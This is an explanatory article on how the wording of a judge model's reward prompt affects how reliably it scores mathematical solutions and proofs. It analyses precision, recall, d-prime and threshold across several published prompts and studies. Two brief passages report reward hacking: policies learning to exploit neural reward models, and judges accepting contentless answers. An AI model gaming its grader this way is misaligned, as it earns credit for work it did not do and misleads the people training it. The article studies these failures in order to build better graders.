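# Reward prompts for scoring mathematical solutions: how a judge model's instructions affect the reliability of its scores

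## What a reward prompt does

A reward prompt is the set of instructions given to a language model that grades another model's output, where the grade is used to train the second model or to choose among its answers. The grading model is called the judge. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever received higher rewards. In mathematics, the attempts are solutions to problems, and the judge decides whether each solution is correct.

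*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model as a function that takes a problem, the reasoning steps and, optionally, further context such as a known correct answer, and typically returns a single number. Some reward models produce that number directly, while a judge, also called a generative reward model or generative verifier, writes a critique first. Because a judge is a language model following instructions, the wording of those instructions can change the number.

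### One score from start to finish

Suppose a problem asks for the greatest number of regions into which four straight lines can divide a plane. The policy writes that one line gives 2 regions, two give 4 and three give 7, and that the increase grows by one each time. It concludes that four lines give 11, which is the correct answer.

Software now drops the problem and the solution into a template. An invented one might read like this, with the slots in curly brackets:

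| Part | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Role | You are grading a solution to a competition mathematics problem. |
| Standard | Accept the solution only if its final answer is right and every step follows from the problem or from earlier steps. Ignore style. |
| Material | Problem: {problem}. Known answer: {reference}. Solution: {solution}. |
| Procedure | Check the steps in order. If you find an error, quote it and stop. |
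| Output format | End with one line that reads VERDICT: CORRECT or VERDICT: INCORRECT. |

The judge writes out an analysis of the solution. Under this prompt, the analysis should point out that the solution extends a pattern from three cases without showing why the pattern continues, and end with "VERDICT: INCORRECT". A parser, usually a few lines of ordinary code, then finds the verdict line and returns 0 for "VERDICT: INCORRECT" or 1 for "VERDICT: CORRECT". The parser also needs a rule for the occasional response that has no verdict line.

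Real prompts vary widely in how many of these parts they spell out. The one in *FAPO* (2025) is close to a minimum. It supplies the problem, the true answer and the solution, and asks for a step-by-step critique followed by "True" or "False" in a box. It assigns no role, and its only standard is the word "correct". *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compares three prompts, one of which is near the other extreme. It casts the judge as a grader for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), forbids it to repair the solution, and has it classify every flaw it finds as a critical error or a gap in justification. Mahdavi and colleagues took all three prompts from earlier work and changed only the output format, so that each response ended in the same kind of tag. The prompts differed in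 strictness, and these differences changed the judge's verdicts considerably, as the next section discusses.

The score can be used for selection, where the policy writes several solutions to one problem and the system keeps the one with the highest score. A single yes-or-no verdict would leave many ties, so Mahdavi and colleagues sampled up to several dozen verdicts for each proof and averaged them. The system can also use the score as a filter and add only the accepted solutions to a dataset for later training.

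A common method for training the policy directly on the judge's scores is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Guo, Yang and colleagues used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, 2025). The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem (16 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), and each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the judge accepts a wrong solution, training can therefore make similar wrong solutions more likely.

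### Why use a model as the grader

When a problem's final answer is a single number or expression, a program can grade a solution by comparing its answer with a known one. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek required their policy to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and checked it with hand-written rules. They didn't use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training. A rule-based checker also takes little compute and returns the same result each time it checks a given answer.

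The trouble is that a correct answer can take many forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on solutions to problems from four mathematical training datasets. Over 99% of what the checkers accepted was correct, but on average they accepted only about 86% of the correct answers, and on the hardest dataset 78%. A checker may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". The share of missed answers also grew as the models writing the solutions got stronger, which is awkward for a method whose purpose is to make them stronger. (The labels came from another language model, GPT-4o, though they agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000.)

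Some of these failures have little to do with mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote nearly 5,000 known answers in ways that preserve their meaning by construction, so any rejection was an error and no human had to adjudicate. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation. It accepted an expression but rejected the same expression followed by a full stop. Another checker wrongly accepted some answers because it tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards. Real solutions do not contain these variants in the proportions Xin generated, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a checker fails in training. They do suggest that it makes sense to fix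 a checker's text handling before paying for a judge.

Better text handling will not settle every case, because whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. Huang and colleagues had a program check each answer first and a small language model recheck only those the program rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the program alone. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which compared a popular rule-based checker with 13 model-based ones, found that a strong model matters most where the answers are hard to verify. Models also make errors, and can be too generous. In one case in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 gave credit for a set of answers that was only partly correct.

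All this concerns problems with a final answer. A proof problem asks for an argument, so there is no final answer to compare. A person or a language model has to read the proof, unless someone first translates it into a formal language that a proof checker can process.

### A right answer and a valid argument

The solution about the four lines had the right answer but an incomplete argument, which is common. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students check the reasoning in solutions by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with final answers. The answer was right for 117 problems (80.1%), but the reasoning was sound for only 39.7%, about half of those 117. A reward based only on the answer would have given full marks to all 117. On the 31 problems from the IMO, the models got 13 answers right, none with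 a sound argument. The annotators applied a demanding standard, under which a single gap makes a solution unsound, and 31 problems is a small sample.

The flaws vary in seriousness. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts them into types. In one example, the solution computes x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks for |x|, so the answer is still correct. In another, the solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero, but x turns out to be 2, so the omission doesn't affect the answer. The "miracle steps" of the title are worse, because a broken chain of reasoning suddenly arrives at the correct expression with nothing to support it. A writer of reward prompts has to decide which of these the policy should be rewarded for.

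A reward prompt may also include a reference, meaning a known correct answer or a worked solution. If only the final answer matters, a judge that has the known answer just compares two expressions, which is far easier than checking mathematics. Without a reference, the judge must work out for itself whether the solution is right, which on a hard problem may take nearly as much ability as solving it. Under the *FAPO* prompt, the judge has the known answer but must still examine the argument. Under the prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the judge has no reference. It must find the earliest flawed step and mark flawed reasoning as flawed even when the final answer is correct. A prompt can also include a marking scheme, which lists what earns and loses points on a particular problem. A later section covers marking schemes.

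Measuring a judge's errors also requires deciding whether "correct" refers to a solution's final answer or its argument. When Mahdavi and colleagues tested judges on final-answer problems, they counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. A judge that rejected a lucky guess for its bad reasoning would therefore have been marked wrong.

### Counting a judge's errors

Once the standard is settled and somebody has labelled a set of solutions by it, three rates describe the judge's performance on that set. Recall, R, is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct.

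Precision differs from the other two in that it depends on the solutions as well as on the judge. Write π for the share of solutions that are correct. Out of all the solutions, the judge accepts a share πR that are correct and a share (1 − π)F that are wrong, so

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a judge with R = 0.95 and F = 0.10 scores 2,000 solutions. If half of them are correct (π = 0.5), it accepts 950 of the 1,000 correct solutions and 100 of the 1,000 wrong ones, so its precision is 950/1,050, or 90%. If the problems are harder and only 100 of the 2,000 solutions are correct (π = 0.05), it accepts 95 of the correct solutions and 190 of the 1,900 wrong ones. R and F are the same, but precision falls to 95/285, or 33%, so two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong solutions.

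Mahdavi and colleagues ran into an extreme version of this. To save themselves the work of grading, they had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for two of the hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs were wrong, and GPT-5 accepted 7 of them. Because π was zero, its precision was also zero, even though its accuracy of about 85% (41 of 48) might seem decent on a mixed set of proofs. Neither a reference solution in the prompt nor a majority vote over five verdicts solved the problem.

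A policy has the most to learn from hard problems, but its correct solutions are also rarest on them. Precision measured on an easier or more balanced test set is therefore of little use to a trainer. R and F are more likely to hold across test sets because they are not calculated from π, although they too can change when solutions become harder to judge.

### Discrimination and threshold

A reward prompt can change R and F in two ways. It might help the judge tell correct solutions from wrong ones, or it might only change how often the judge accepts a solution, whether correct or not. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each effect. The formulas below follow *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* (Huang and Ferreira, 2020), which applies them to people's judgments of whether sentences sound acceptable.

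The theory supposes that every solution makes some impression of correctness on the judge. Correct solutions make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and each group's impressions follow a bell curve. The judge accepts whatever lies above a certain point. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off measured from the midpoint between them:

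d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −(z(R) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) ≈ 1.64 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28. The judge in the example above has d′ ≈ 2.93 and c ≈ −0.18. A negative c means that the judge leans towards accepting solutions, and a positive c towards rejecting them.

If only the threshold rises, the judge accepts fewer solutions, both correct and incorrect, so F falls, which is desirable, but R falls too. If only discrimination improves, R rises and F falls. The table compares the judge from the example with two variants, one differing only in threshold and the other only in discrimination.

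| Judge | d′ | c | R | F | Precision at π = 0.5 | Precision at π = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.93 | −0.18 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 90% | 33% |
| Higher threshold | 2.93 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.025 | 97% | 64% |
| Better discrimination | 3.50 | −0.18 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 94% | 47% |

The judge with the higher threshold has the best precision in both columns, but it is no better than the original at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. It rejects 17% of correct solutions, compared with 5% for the original, and precision alone does not reveal this increase. Whether the higher precision justifies the extra rejections depends on π and on how harmful it is to miss a correct solution.

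There is some evidence that the contents of a prompt can shift a model's threshold while leaving its discrimination roughly unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied a different task, in which models judged whether a text came from an AI. Raising the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while discrimination stayed roughly constant. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer regardless of the prompt. The paper concludes that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt.

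Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, come closer to the case of reward prompts, since their three models judged solutions to mathematical problems. They kept the judging request identical and varied what came before it. In one condition the context already held a finished exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. With three models and five wordings of the instructions there were 15 combinations, and in all 15 the threshold moved towards accepting more solutions. The shift survived a correction for multiple comparisons in 13 of them, while the change in discrimination survived in none. That is weaker than a finding of no change: the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for c, and most of the estimates leaned slightly towards better discrimination.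 (Anyone comparing figures should know that Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat an error in the solution as the signal, so a higher c in their results means a more lenient judge, the reverse of the convention here.)

In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's experiment, the leniency was probably an improvement. One of the models, Ministral-3-14B, had initially rejected 69% of correct solutions, and when they read 50 of its objections to correct work, 41 were mistaken.

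## How strict to tell the judge to be

A reward prompt can set the threshold directly by stating how much a solution may leave out and still pass. Mahdavi and colleagues compared three prompts, General Summary, OPC and GIMO, that differ in this respect.

### What the three prompts ask for

General Summary, the least specific prompt, comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in worked solutions. It tells the judge to go through the steps in order, recalculate where useful, stop at the first error and suggest a correction. It does not define an error, so the judge has to decide whether a step with no justification counts as one.

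The OPC prompt lists the gaps that the judge should forgive. It is named after the dataset in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), for which Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 people with olympiad experience grade over 5,000 proofs written by language models. They worried that the human graders would be too strict, so they wrote guidelines on what a correct proof may omit, and then gave judge models almost the same text. A proof passes if it would earn at least 5 of the usual 7 points. It may contain a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, miss an edge case that is easy to settle, or skip a step that needs little reasoning. It fails if it calls a non-obvious step trivial, leaves out heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proving it, or cites a theorem that a quick online search would not find. The prompt also shows the judge the policy's instructions, which included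 not skipping steps. If the policy calls a step trivial anyway, the judge should assume that the policy can't derive it. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) still used this prompt, with minor changes, for the much newer GPT-5.4.

Under GIMO, the olympiad-grader prompt from the previous section, the judge accepts a solution only if every step is rigorously justified. The judge classifies each flaw as either a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the chain of logic, and the judge should not check anything that depends on it. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may well be true but whose argument is incomplete, so the judge should assume the conclusion and continue checking.

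Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, wrote the GIMO prompt to help a model revise its solutions, not to score them. The model drafts a solution, the verifier lists its faults, and the model revises the draft, repeatedly. The system accepts a draft only after it passes five checks in a row. Huang and Yang noticed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that were "only slightly beyond trivial statements". They based this on long use of the verifier and did not measure its error rates. A false alarm did little harm in their system, because an optional review step could delete it, and otherwise the model could explain the step more fully in the next draft. But when the verdict is used as a reward, a false alarm gives a correct solution a score of zero.

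Mahdavi and colleagues' change to the output format also affects how strict the judge is. In the original bug report, the judge could describe a solution as viable but incomplete. Their version has to end in yes or no, and a judge that follows the opening instruction will answer no for an incomplete solution.

The standards differ on the solution about four lines in a plane, which extends a pattern from three cases without proving it. OPC lists this as a reason to reject a proof, and GIMO would also reject it, as a justification gap. General Summary doesn't specify how to treat it, and a judge that only rechecks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. If the solution instead proved the pattern but made a harmless slip in one line, OPC would allow the judge to accept it, but GIMO would not.

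### What the wording did to the verdicts

The main test used 204 proofs for problems from three 2025 competitions: the USA Mathematical Olympiad, the IMO, and the International Mathematics Competition for university students. Human graders had marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Three open-weight models acted as judges, with no reference in the prompt. Each verdict was the majority vote of five responses, and Mahdavi and colleagues averaged the results over 32 random seeds.

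They published precision and recall, but not the share of the 204 proofs that were correct. The last column of the table therefore restates their figures in a form that can be calculated without that share. A judge with recall R accepts 100R out of 100 correct proofs. With precision P, it also accepts (1 − P)/P wrong proofs for each correct one it accepts. It therefore accepts 100 × R × (1 − P)/P wrong proofs for every 100 correct proofs in the set.

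| Judge | Prompt | Precision | Recall | Wrong proofs accepted per 100 correct proofs available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General Summary | 18% | 100% | 447 |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 23% | 100% | 337 |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 58% | 87% | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General Summary | 42% | 95% | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 46% | 99% | 115 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 94% | 45% | 3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | General Summary | 20% | 95% | 367 |
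| GLM-4.5-Air | OPC | 21% | 96% | 363 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | GIMO | 55% | 84% | 70 |

If a trainer used Qwen3-30B with General Summary on these proofs, more than four-fifths of the rewards would go to wrong proofs. OPC does slightly better. GIMO removes about 80% of the remaining false acceptances, but it also makes the judge reject 13 of every 100 correct proofs.

How many correct proofs a strict prompt rejects depends heavily on the model. With the same GIMO text, GPT-OSS-120B accepts almost no wrong proofs but rejects more than half of the correct ones. One plausible explanation is that a more capable model finds more gaps, any of which is grounds for rejection under GIMO. Models can also differ in leniency for reasons unrelated to the prompt's wording. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compared the scores of several judge models with those of human experts on university-level proofs. Llama 4 Maverick scored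 42.5% of the solutions higher than the expert did and only 8.7% lower, while DeepSeek-V3 leaned further towards strictness. Somebody who runs a published prompt on another model therefore shouldn't expect the same threshold.

Recall also varied with the set of proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues ran the same prompts on 429 proofs that experts had scored out of 7, and counted scores of 6 or 7 as correct. GPT-OSS-120B's recall under GIMO was 26% on this set, compared with 45% on the previous one. Some of the rejections of correct proofs follow directly from the instructions, since GIMO makes no allowance for small flaws, which a proof with 6 points usually has.

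### Does a strict judge see better?

The rise in precision under GIMO could come from better discrimination or only from a higher threshold. Calculating d′ (discrimination) and c (threshold) requires the false-positive rate F, and calculating F requires the share of solutions that are correct.

Mahdavi and colleagues built one test set where that share is known. They took 19 hard final-answer problems and, for each problem, collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. With π = 0.5, the precision formula rearranges to

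F = R(1 − P)/P.

For Qwen3-30B under GIMO, the published precision is 64.85% and the recall is 15.53%. This gives F = 0.1553 × 0.3515/0.6485 ≈ 0.084. Then z(0.1553) ≈ −1.01 and z(0.084) ≈ −1.38, so d′ ≈ −1.01 + 1.38 ≈ 0.36 (using unrounded values) and c ≈ (1.01 + 1.38)/2 ≈ 1.20. The same steps give the table's values for the other two prompts. All values of F, d′ and c in this section are new calculations from the study's published averages.

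| Prompt (Qwen3-30B, final answers) | Precision | R | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 58% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.38 |
| OPC | 60% | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| GIMO | 65% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 1.20 |

All three values of d′ are poor. Under GIMO, the judge rejected most solutions, yet about a third of those it accepted had wrong final answers. On these figures, the strict prompt greatly raised the threshold but did not improve discrimination. The results for GLM-4.5-Air are similar, with d′ at about 0.60, 0.90 and 0.54 for the three prompts in the same order. GPT-OSS-120B discriminates much better, with d′ at about 1.45 under General Summary and 1.41 under OPC. Under GIMO, it accepted only 2% of the solutions with right answers, too few for a meaningful d′.

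These results don't establish that strict wording makes a judge worse. The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves of the same width. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold even when the judge's ability doesn't, and the thresholds here are far apart. The averages are also less certain than they would be with 32 independent samples, because all 32 seeds used solutions to the same 19 problems.

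A bigger difficulty is that the labels cover only the final answer, so the calculation counts it as an error when a strict judge rejects a right answer with an unsound argument. In the competition solutions that Guo and colleagues checked, only about half of the right answers came with a sound argument. If the same was true here, and every right-answer solution GIMO accepted was sound, the judge would have accepted about 31% of the sound solutions. That is twice the measured recall but still low, so flawed reasoning probably doesn't account for all the rejections. It could easily account for the gap in d′ between GIMO and OPC, though.

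The 429 expert-scored proofs allow a fairer comparison because their labels concern the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues do not state how many of these proofs are correct, but their other figures let us calculate the share, π. GPT-OSS-120B with the OPC prompt had a precision (P) of 73.62%, a recall (R) of 78.51% and an accuracy of 89.12%. Its errors were rejected correct proofs, π(1 − R), and accepted wrong ones, πR(1 − P)/P. Together these make up 10.88% of the proofs, so π is about 0.22. F is then R(1 − P)/P multiplied by 0.22/0.78, and d′ and c follow as before.

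| Prompt (expert-scored proofs) | Qwen3-30B: d′ | c | GPT-OSS-120B: d′ | c | GLM-4.5-Air: d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Summary | 1.14 | −0.53 | 1.78 | 0.45 | 1.23 | −0.30 |
| OPC | 1.61 | −0.54 | 2.20 | 0.31 | 1.64 | −0.40 |
| GIMO | 1.79 | 0.75 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 0.63 |

Moving from General Summary to OPC raises d′ by between 0.4 and 0.5 for every judge and barely changes the threshold. Moving from OPC to GIMO raises the threshold by between 1.0 and 1.3, while d′ rises slightly for two judges and falls slightly for the third. So GIMO's strictness mostly makes judges accept fewer proofs. Whether a proof with a small gap counts as correct depends on what the graders forgive, which a judge has to guess if the prompt doesn't specify it. The OPC prompt describes a standard close to the experts' own (5 points to pass, compared with their 6), which probably helps the judge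 agree with them. It also differs from General Summary in other ways, such as including the policy's instructions, so the list of forgivable gaps may not account for the whole gain.

If this is right, a prompt writer should find out what standard the labels follow and write it down before deciding how strict to sound. Describing the standard well still leaves much of the problem unsolved. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors worth a chosen number of points. Across 20 models and three prompt templates, no judge matched the human grades as closely as two human annotators matched each other.

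### Training the judge on labelled proofs

Because the wording mattered so much, Mahdavi and colleagues tested whether training could make it matter less. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B as a judge on the human-labelled training proofs of the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), rewarding it when its verdict matched the human label. They did this once with the OPC prompt and once with the GIMO prompt.

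On the 204 competition proofs, the difference between the prompts nearly disappeared after training. Before training, OPC had 23% precision and 100% recall, and GIMO had 58% and 87%. After training, OPC had 54% and 95%, and GIMO had 50% and 96%. The number of wrong proofs accepted per 100 correct ones available fell from 337 to 80 for OPC and rose from 64 to 97 for GIMO.

The judge using GIMO therefore became more lenient with training, even though the prompt demands rigour in every step, probably because of the labels. The human graders had passed proofs worth 5 points or more, so the judge lost the reward whenever it followed GIMO strictly and rejected such a proof for a forgivable gap. Training would then have taught both versions the graders' standard, whatever the prompt said. If so, the grading guidelines for the labels matter more than the wording of the prompt when training a judge.

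The trained OPC judge had a precision of 54% and a recall of 95%, while the untrained GIMO judge had 58% and 87%. On this test, changing the prompt achieved roughly as much as training on 128 high-end GPUs.

The results on the final-answer problems raise doubts about what the judge had learned. With the OPC prompt, precision rose from 60% to 63%, a change smaller than the variation between seeds, while recall fell from 67% to 17%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training made the judge "better calibrated" and mainly taught it to recognise proofs with the wrong style, such as those with missing justifications, without improving its understanding of the mathematics.

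The d′ calculation supports most of this reading. On final answers, d′ fell from 0.60 to about 0.32 and the threshold rose from −0.15 to 1.11, which made the trained judge very similar to the untrained one with the GIMO prompt (0.36 and 1.20). On the expert-scored proofs, the threshold also rose, from −0.54 to 0.54, but d′ rose too, from 1.61 to 1.92, so the judge got somewhat better at predicting what experts would pass. A judge that had learned to look for missing justifications would show this pattern, since experts deduct points for them and a solution with none can still have a wrong final answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because rejecting a lucky guess still counts as an error on the final-answer test, and because with the GIMO prompt, training slightly raised d′ on final answers, from 0.36 to 0.45.

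Dekoninck and colleagues had earlier trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge on 1,733 proofs from the same corpus. Its accuracy on 292 held-out proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, close to that of much larger models. They then tested it on 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition they had kept almost entirely out of the training data. Accuracy on these rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, each figure with a margin of error of three to four points. When the majority of five verdicts decided each judgment, training raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.0%. Some of the skill carried over to the new problems, but most of the improvement seems to have been specific to proofs like those in training.

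### Teaching a judge the standard without showing it

Written criteria, like human labels, can build a standard into a judge. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving the criteria to a second model. It uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student reads a problem and two candidate solutions and writes a judgment of which is better. The teacher, a model already trained to judge mathematics, then reads the student's text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Training makes the student more likely to write the tokens that the teacher rates more probable than the student did, and less likely to write the others. The teacher sees the mathematics criteria while it assigns these probabilities, but the student never does, so its prompt contains no mathematical standard when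 it is later used as a judge.

The criteria are short. The judge should base its verdict on whether the final answer is correct and ignore length, polish and confidence. It should solve the problem itself before comparing the solutions, check the result against the problem's conditions, such as the domain or required units, and look for slips in the intermediate steps. It should check the answer even when both solutions agree, because both may contain the same mistake. GIMO, by contrast, tells the judge to act as a verifier, not a solver.

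Su and colleagues ran the method with and without the criteria on 12 groups of benchmark questions covering mathematics, code and safety, each subject with its own criteria. Overall accuracy was 1.70 points higher with the criteria. All three subjects improved, safety the most and mathematics the least. The judgments also became about a quarter longer, from an average of 3,488 tokens to 4,395. The criteria may have helped by prompting more checking, whatever their content, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the content.

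The judge in this study always chose between two solutions. A stricter judge would mark both down and might still prefer the same one. Since a shift in threshold alone can't raise accuracy at picking the better solution, the result is informative about how well the judge distinguishes better solutions from worse ones. The study doesn't measure how many wrong solutions the judge would accept if it scored them one at a time.

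The method was tested only on students with 7 billion parameters. It also needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out commercial models that return only text, and the student learns the teacher's errors along with its standard. For most people who write a reward prompt, putting the criteria in the prompt is much simpler, and a gain of under two points is a weak reason to use this method instead.

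### When to be strict and when to be lenient

The choice depends on how often the policy is right, how well the judge distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones, and which error does more damage. For example, on the expert-scored proofs, GPT-OSS-120B has R ≈ 0.79 and F ≈ 0.079 with OPC, and R ≈ 0.26 and F ≈ 0.004 with GIMO. The table applies these rates to 1,000 solutions.

| Share of solutions that are correct | Prompt | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Precision |
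|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | OPC | 39 of 50 | 75 of 950 | 34% |
| 5% | GIMO | 13 of 50 | 4 of 950 | 78% |
| 50% | OPC | 393 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 91% |
| 50% | GIMO | 131 of 500 | 2 of 500 | 99% |

When correct solutions are rare, the lenient standard gives most of the rewards to wrong solutions, so strictness is worth the correct solutions it rejects. When half of the solutions are correct, the strict standard rejects 262 more correct solutions than the lenient one and accepts 38 fewer wrong ones. If both errors are equally harmful, GIMO is better for this judge when fewer than about 13% of solutions are correct, and OPC is better above that. If accepting a wrong solution does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the threshold rises to about 30%.

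For Qwen3-30B, the crossover is at about 50% if both kinds of error are equally harmful. Under OPC this weaker judge accepts around 40% of wrong proofs, so a strict prompt can help it much more. The crossover percentages hold only if R and F stay the same as the problems get harder, which they may not, so they are a guide to the direction of the choice rather than exact cut-offs.

The right strictness also depends on how the score is used. When the judge filters solutions for a training dataset, a strict standard is usually safer, because the policy can write more solutions to replace those it wrongly rejects. When the system only picks the best of several solutions, the threshold matters little as long as the averaged scores still differ, so it makes more sense to choose the prompt with the higher d′.

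In GRPO training, if the judge rejects every solution in a group, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. With groups of 16 solutions, each with a 5% chance of being correct, about 81% of groups would contain no rewarded correct solution under GIMO, compared with 53% under OPC. But an average group under OPC would also contain about 1.2 rewarded wrong solutions and only 0.6 rewarded correct ones, so training would often reinforce wrong solutions. Neither prompt is attractive for problems this hard, and it may be better to leave them out until the policy improves.

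Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in *QED-Nano* when they trained a small model to write olympiad proofs. They removed problems that their starting model never solved and those it found very easy. They also had the judge award 0 to 7 points under a marking scheme, so partial progress could earn some credit.

A writer can also make the judge stricter without changing the prompt, by requiring several verdicts to agree. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that requiring a unanimous vote gave higher precision but lower recall than requiring a majority. The prompt can then describe the intended standard accurately, without exaggerating the demand for rigour to compensate for a lenient model.

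## What to show the judge besides the solution

The judge has to work out whether the mathematics meets the standard, however well the prompt describes it. The prompt writer can help by including the problem, the correct answer, a worked solution or a marking scheme. These differ in how hard they are to obtain and in how they can mislead the judge.

### The problem and the correct answer

The problem is already available to include in the judge's prompt, since the policy needed it too. A judge of proofs needs it because a sound argument may prove the wrong statement. A judge of final answers may need it to tell whether the question asked for degrees or radians. But if the prompt contains the known answer, the judge can often compare it with the submitted answer without seeing the problem. Leaving the problem out may be worth trying, because Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token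 to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges can accept answers with no content, and that omitting the problem substantially reduced this.

The problem itself may be faulty. When Qu and colleagues collected about 5,000 olympiad problems from a forum and competition archives, they discarded some because the text gave away the answer or the question was badly posed.

Correct answers are also easy to get for most competition problems, because the organisers publish them. But a known answer helps the judge much less in scoring a proof than in checking a final answer, and it may make a bad proof look better than it is.

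One of the seven wrong proofs that GPT-5 accepted in the test by Mahdavi and colleagues shows how that might happen. The problem asks for which k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0) to C(n, n) is divisible by n + 1 for every n. The proof gives the right answer, all even k. To show that even k work, it counts coloured polygons with n + 1 corners. It correctly shows that the number of polygons is a multiple of n + 1, but then claims that the polygons correspond one to one with the objects counted by the sum. Each object actually corresponds to n + 1 polygons, one for each rotation, so the argument shows only that n + 1 times the sum is divisible by n + 1, which is true whatever the sum is. GPT-5 called the correspondence clear and added that "the conclusion matches the ground truth". A single verdict can't establish that the correct answer influenced the judge, but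 a prompt writer who supplies an answer to a proof problem should probably add that reaching it is no evidence that the argument is valid.

### With and without extra material

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the OPC prompt, which lists forgivable gaps, with and without extra material on the three test sets from the previous section. The extra material was the correct answer for final-answer problems, and a marking scheme for the 204 competition proofs and the 429 expert-scored proofs. The d′ values below are new calculations using the same method as before, which doesn't work for the competition proofs.

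| Judge | Test set | Precision | Recall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Final answers | 60% → 92% | 67% → 77% | 0.60 → 2.27 |
| Qwen3-30B | Competition proofs | 23% → 24% | 100% → 100% | |
| Qwen3-30B | Expert-scored proofs | 39% → 61% | 91% → 85% | 1.61 → 2.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Final answers | 86% → 99.6% | 50% → 49% | 1.41 → 2.87 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Competition proofs | 46% → 44% | 99% → 100% | |
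| GPT-OSS-120B | Expert-scored proofs | 74% → 80% | 79% → 80% | 2.20 → 2.43 |

The largest gains are on final answers, but the prompt now contained the answer that decides the label, so these gains don't mean that the judges became better at checking mathematics. Even with that answer, Qwen3-30B accepted about 6.5% of the solutions with wrong answers, and GPT-OSS-120B rejected half of the solutions with right answers. Many of these rejections may be justified, since under the OPC prompt the judge assesses the whole argument, not only the final answer. The prompt's wording matters here too. With another prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues tried, Qwen3-30B reached 99% precision and 95% recall when given the known answer.

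On proofs, the scheme's effect depends on the test set. For every 100 correct competition proofs available, Qwen3-30B accepted 308 wrong ones with the scheme and 337 without it. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with the scheme, accepting 125 instead of 115. On the expert-scored proofs, Qwen3-30B's false-positive rate fell from about 40% to 15%. Some of that fall came from a higher threshold (c rose from −0.54 to 0.00), which lowered recall by six points. But d′ also rose by 0.44, about as much as when the same judge moved from General Summary to OPC.

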